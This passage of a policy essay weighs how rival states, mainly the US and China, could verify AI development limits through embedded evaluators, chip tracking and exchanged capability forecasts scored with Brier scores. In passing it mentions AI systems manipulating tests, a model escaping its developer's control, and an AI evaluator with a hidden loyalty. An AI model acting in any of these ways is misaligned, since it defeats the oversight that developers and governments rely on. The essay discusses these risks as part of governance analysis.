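Many of these problems arise because inspectors see only a model and a score. An embedded evaluator would also see how the developer built the model, which other models the developer has, and what its staff believe about them. Amodei proposed that these evaluators check a company's safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He called their access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

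Anthropic has begun to do this. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic planned to give evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. It also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to embedded evaluators too.

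This access helps most with the first two questions. An evaluator who can see internal systems can find out which model the engineers use, and can test a model months before release. Access also helps with elicitation, because the evaluator can learn from the developer's best results.

But close access does not always produce agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. If a friendly evaluator with that much evidence can disagree with a company about the company's own threshold, rival governments should expect such disputes too.

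The banking comparison also has limits. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR is a nonprofit that works at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its public disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold is some evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among the principles for a proposed law, and such a law could make their access harder to withdraw.

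### What would persuade a rival state?

China has little reason to trust an American nonprofit that American companies have chosen to let in, and the United States would have as little reason to trust a Chinese institute in a Chinese laboratory. Each state would probably want several changes before relying on such evaluators.

The agreement would have to guarantee evaluators a right of access, so that neither a company nor its government could end it after an awkward finding. That right would have to cover government and military laboratories as well as companies. Each side would need a say in choosing the evaluators. The evaluators would need to bring their own tests, choose which staff to question, and have a protected way to report a violation to both governments at once.

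Reporting is the hardest of these to arrange. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them. Domestic readers who already trust METR may find that acceptable, but a rival government would get an unsupported assurance about a possible threat to its security. If it appointed some of the evaluators, it could rely on people who had seen the evidence, but those people would also know the other side's best training methods. Although a company can dismiss or sue an evaluator who leaks secrets, it has little recourse against one who takes them back to Beijing or Washington.

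A compromise would be to limit the evaluators' report to a few agreed answers, such as whether any model had crossed the threshold and whether the evaluators had received all the access they requested. Joint teams could then keep the details on site. This would protect documents better than ideas, because evaluators could still remember the training methods they had seen.

Scher and Thiergart mention a more distant possibility, an AI evaluator that both states trust. It could examine the weights and records inside a secure facility and report only its conclusion. But each state would first have to establish that the evaluator had no hidden loyalty to the other, which is much the same testing problem.

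### The model that nobody declares

All of these methods work only on models that inspectors know about. If a state hides its most capable model, even flawless tests of its other models can miss a violation.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden model above the threshold. The rival's declared model then stays below the threshold on every test. It would have done so whether or not a hidden model existed, so the estimate should stay at 20%. Evidence about a hidden model has to come from places where it could leave a trace. If chip tracking has a 60% chance of exposing a hidden model and finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 9%. If whistleblower channels have an independent 50% chance and also produce nothing, it falls to about 5%.

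The useful evidence depends on where the model is. At a declared laboratory, embedded evaluators could look for code that no declared model or employee wrote, or for computing time that is unaccounted for. They could also ask why a declared model had improved more than expected from known research. At an undeclared site, the other state would depend on chip tracking, informants and its own intelligence services. It would be most likely to find a project during training, which needs more chips and people than running the finished model would.

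## What exchanging forecasts could still support

A state's own researchers usually know better than any inspector how close the state is to a capability threshold, because they know which training runs are coming and how the latest experiments went. Their estimates may be wrong, but a rival that heard them would have more time to prepare. Two governments could exchange such estimates even if neither could prove it was keeping to a limit.

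### What the states would exchange

A useful forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability. For example, a state might give a 10% chance that by 30 June one of its systems will complete half of a jointly agreed set of AI research projects without help. The state would also give the reasons for its estimate, such as two large training runs planned for the spring and a method that cut the computation needed by three quarters in small tests. Without those details, the other side could not tell a careful estimate from a guess, or adjust the estimate if a training run slipped by three months.

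A forecast is easier for a state to offer than a promise, but much harder to enforce. If a state says it has no system above the agreed threshold, that statement is true or false when made, and it can keep or break a promise not to build one. But if it forecasts a 10% chance of an event and the event happens, it has neither lied nor broken its word.

If the parties have also agreed on a threshold, they need to word the forecast questions carefully. A state that intends to comply would forecast a near-zero chance of crossing the threshold, so its forecast wouldn't show how close it could get. A forecast of when the state could cross if it didn't stop would be more useful, but nobody could check it if the state did stop. The parties would therefore also need forecasts of permitted progress below the threshold, such as a test score or how much AI speeds up a standard research task.

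### Warning instead of a cap

Daley argues for a similar bargain called reciprocal warning. In the essay's main example, the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation before it begins, and a jointly governed technical body compares the declarations with records of chip use. Both sides may keep developing AI, and each has less reason to fear a surprise. Daley considers this bargain weaker than a capability cap but still useful. A forecast exchange would extend the declarations from planned computation to expected results, which matter more as algorithms improve.

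The leading state gives away more by exchanging forecasts. Daley thinks it might still want reciprocal warning if it expects both sides to continue development, doubts that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and fears a sudden emergency mobilisation more than it values secrecy. If the United States is nine months ahead and expects to keep roughly that lead whatever China learns, it loses little by giving warning, and it gets notice if China finds a shortcut. But if it expects its AI systems to widen the lead by doing research that China's systems cannot do, secrecy becomes more valuable every month, and Daley expects it to refuse.

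Faster software progress makes surprises more likely, so warnings become more valuable, but it may also make a lead worth hiding. Nobody yet knows whether AI research can keep accelerating on fixed hardware, so a leader cannot be sure which effect will be stronger. Daley thinks reciprocal warning is most plausible when neither side can count on a temporary lead becoming permanent, so this uncertainty favors such an exchange.

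### Earlier warning systems

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The agreement makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though it doesn't limit launches. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch, so a launch without notice is easy to spot. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give these notices.

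The Vienna Document, an agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, comes closer to a forecast exchange. Each November, members send one another a calendar of their larger military exercises for the following year. They give details at least 42 days before an exercise involving 9,000 troops or more. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved are exempt from this advance notice, and Russia has held very large ones. A member worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered near its border. Its foreign minister said Russia had not replied, and Russia invaded less than two weeks later. The lack of a reply was a warning, but satellite images had already shown the buildup, whereas there might be no other evidence if a state refused to explain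 its AI forecasts.

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly returns on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These returns are declarations rather than forecasts, but they show what can happen to an exchange when nobody checks it. In most years, fewer than half of the members sent one. The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while it ran a large secret weapons programme. Daley notes that the convention still has no standing system of international verification.

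The missile notices work well because each side can see the launches for itself. AI forecasts would be harder to check, like the biological returns, unless the parties chose to forecast events that outsiders could observe.

### The US-China incident channel

Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, American officials proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments announced that they would set up an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing it as a channel for "SI incidents"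 and the Chinese government describing it as one for "AI incidents".

The United States and China were still developing their direct alert channel on 12 November and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

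*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They have no means of verification or enforcement. Incident reports also come after the event, so they would cover a model that has escaped its developer's control but not one that will probably be able to automate research by next spring. The governments could use the same channel to exchange forecasts, and their talks on testing could help them agree on what counts as crossing a threshold.

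In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes something closer to that. The two states would agree on early warning signs, which could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the states would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached that capability. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. But most of the signs are visible only from inside a laboratory, so the states would still depend on each other's reports or on embedded evaluators.

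### Checking a forecast afterwards

Once the date has passed, the parties can compare the forecast with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose a state gives a 10% chance that one of its systems will pass the research test by June, and the system passes in May. The state scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If no system had passed, it would have scored 0.01.

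A state that wants a low score does best by giving its real estimate. If it believes the probability is q but states p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The state can reduce only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If it believes the probability is 60% but reports 10%, it can expect a score of 0.49 instead of 0.24. But this gives it a reason to report honestly only to the extent that it cares about its reputation as a forecaster, and it may care much more about a military lead.

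A single score of 0.81 proves little, because an event with a true probability of 10% happens one time in ten. A longer record is more informative. If a state gives 10% to each of 20 independent events, about two should happen. The parties might ask for an explanation if five or more do. They would then question an honest state about 4% of the time. If the state privately believed each probability was 30% while reporting 10%, they would question it about 76% of the time.

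The outcomes of AI forecasts are unlikely to be independent, though, because one new training method may improve mathematics, programming and biology together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a breakthrough, and each of five forecast events has an 82% chance of happening with it and a 2% chance without it. Each event then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that three or more happen is also nearly 10%, compared with less than 1% if they were independent. Several bad scores are therefore a reason to ask questions, but not enough to support an accusation.

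Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a miss of about this size. On a forecasting panel, he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the result stands, his score is 0.86. He had no secret model to hide, and most experts did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

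The parties could ask independent forecasters the same questions, to allow for events that surprised everyone. If the state and the independent forecasters all gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened, the state was probably as surprised as the rest. If the independent forecasters gave it 50% and the state gave it 10% despite knowing more, the state would have more to explain.

### A hidden system never settles the question

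This scoring depends on knowing whether the event happened. If the state's system passes the test in April and the government keeps it secret, the parties will record in June that the event did not happen. The state's 10% forecast will then score 0.01 instead of 0.81, so hiding the system improves the state's record.

Exchanging more forecasts would not solve the problem of hidden models. A state could accurately forecast the capabilities of its declared models for years, and earn a reputation for honesty, while a separate laboratory worked on a hidden one. If the other parties discovered the hidden model two years later, they could correct the state's forecasting score, but the state would already have gained the advantage.

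A state could also manipulate the outcome without hiding a model. It could postpone a test until July and truthfully report that no system had passed by June. To prevent this, the parties would need to set the testing dates in advance or let embedded evaluators choose them.

Exchanged forecasts would be more useful if they mainly covered events that the other side can confirm, such as the size of a declared training run or a declared model's score on a shared test. These forecasts can show whether a state understands its visible programme and reports on it honestly, but they provide almost no evidence about a hidden one.

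### How well people have forecast AI

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd says it would have worked well to assume that anything they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

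| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

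Todd attributes his early errors partly to often forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also says he misjudged how test scores rise. Under steady exponential progress, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

Some forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very fast path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. But the scenario was too cautious in places. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised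 revenue in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders' better forecasting record suggests that inside information helps, which supports exchanging forecasts instead of leaving each state to guess. But those leaders had investors to impress, so any bias probably made them optimistic, whereas a state bound by a capability threshold would have reason to make its progress look slow. Nobody has tested how well governments forecast their own AI programmes when they have that incentive.

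AI companies already publish expectations, but seldom in a form that anyone could score. Pachocki wrote in November that OpenAI might "conceivably" see many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expected further "transformative capabilities" at a pretraining loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Neither statement includes a probability, and "transformative" could mean many things.

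The loss range at least allows a rough calculation. OpenAI's unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or in nearly a year and a half at its pace before then. A treaty planner would want to know which pace OpenAI expects and why.

It is even harder to say what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. States might forecast the loss of their next model fairly well and still be surprised by its abilities.

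### What large errors do to a treaty trigger

The parties might agree to meet and lower their limits once the median forecast puts the threshold within 12 months. Suppose the first forecast is 36 months, and progress then runs three times as fast as expected. The forecasters track each advance correctly but keep assuming the old pace. After eight months, they have seen 24 months' worth of expected progress, so their forecast drops to 12 months and the parties meet. But at the actual pace the threshold is only four months away, which is too soon if the parties need six months to respond.

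An error of this size is plausible. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% about a year later. The opposite error would be less dangerous but still harmful. If progress ran at 65% of the expected pace, the expected 12 months would be about 18, and the states would begin restricting research half a year earlier than intended.

Frequent updates would help, especially if forecasters revised their estimates of how fast capability is growing as well as how far it is from the threshold. The parties could also act on an earlier date than the median, such as the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. That would give more warning but also more false alarms, so the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse.

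A trigger also gives states a reason to understate their forecasts. If a forecast of 20% leads to limits on the state that gives it, that state has a reason to say 19%. To reduce this incentive, the parties could also count forecasts from the rival state and an independent panel, and act if any two of the three reached 20%. The panel would know less than the state's own researchers, but it would have less reason to understate its forecast.

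### What states could use forecasts for

Forecasts could help inspectors decide where and when to look. If a state reports that two training runs will finish in March and may produce models close to the threshold, inspectors can be on site in April. They can also check the facts behind the forecast. If the state declared a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the chips performed 10²⁶, that is evidence of a false declaration, whatever probability the state gave of reaching the threshold.

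Forecasts might also make scheduled reductions in a compute limit less arbitrary. If they narrowed the range of expected yearly efficiency growth from 2–10 times to 3–5 times, the highest and lowest estimates of the right limit after two years would differ by less than threefold, instead of 25-fold. A state that wanted a looser limit would still be tempted to give a low forecast.

A sharp change in a forecast could trigger consultation, with a deadline for answering, as in the Vienna Document. A state whose estimate rose from 5% to 30% in a month would have to explain what had changed, which might be a new method, a successful experiment or a different forecaster.

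Perhaps the most valuable use of exchanged forecasts is to help states agree on responses before anyone needs them. Daley wants the parties to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. Governments can negotiate these terms more calmly while a forecast still gives them time. Once a state has trained and copied a forbidden model, Daley says, detection provides "information, not a warning".

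Forecasts cannot prove compliance, because a cheating state can forecast the same low chance of crossing the threshold as a compliant one. If 90% of compliant states and 85% of cheating states would do so, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94, so a low forecast barely changes the odds that a state is cheating. A high forecast is better evidence of how close a state is to the threshold, because a state with something to hide would seldom report one.

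### How an exchange could backfire

States may bluff in the forecasts they exchange. A state that is ahead could give low estimates to keep its rival relaxed, and one that is behind could exaggerate the danger to persuade the leader to stop. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses this problem with two competing AI laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning may not lead to joint action if the rival suspects exaggeration. Each laboratory also demands too much evidence before it acts, because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning can go unheeded. States could have the same problem, which is another reason for them to agree on responses before either knows which will warn first.

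A bluff can also harm the state that makes it. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. American fears of a "missile gap" then helped justify a large build-up, although by September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

Honest forecasts carry a different risk, because they reveal who is ahead. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Rivals can therefore disclose sensitive information to each other without a treaty, but these two companies are in the same country and published past results. A forecast that explained its reasoning would reveal planned training runs and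 promising research, which are more useful to a competitor than past results.

States could reveal less by exchanging ranges, such as "below 5%" or "5% to 20%", and showing the supporting details only to a joint team. This would make the forecasts harder to score, and a rival could still combine them with other evidence, such as power use and hiring, to work out how a programme was organised. Daley warns that a state has to consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data, as well as what analysts can infer today.

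A rival that learns it is losing might sabotage the leading state's project rather than try to catch up. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the argument that major powers would sabotage a competitor they saw making significant progress towards superintelligence, because they would expect the winner to dominate the world. A leading state that believed this would be reluctant to forecast success six months in advance. The rival might also misread an honest forecast of a 30% chance of success as near certainty and attack a project that would have failed anyway.

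A forecast meant to calm the race could instead speed it up. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States Congress passed a major education act within a year, and the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. The essay argues that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. Soviet scientists had announced their plans for a satellite in 1955, with much less effect. AI forecasts might likewise be too easy to ignore to start a race, but then they would not prompt precautions either.
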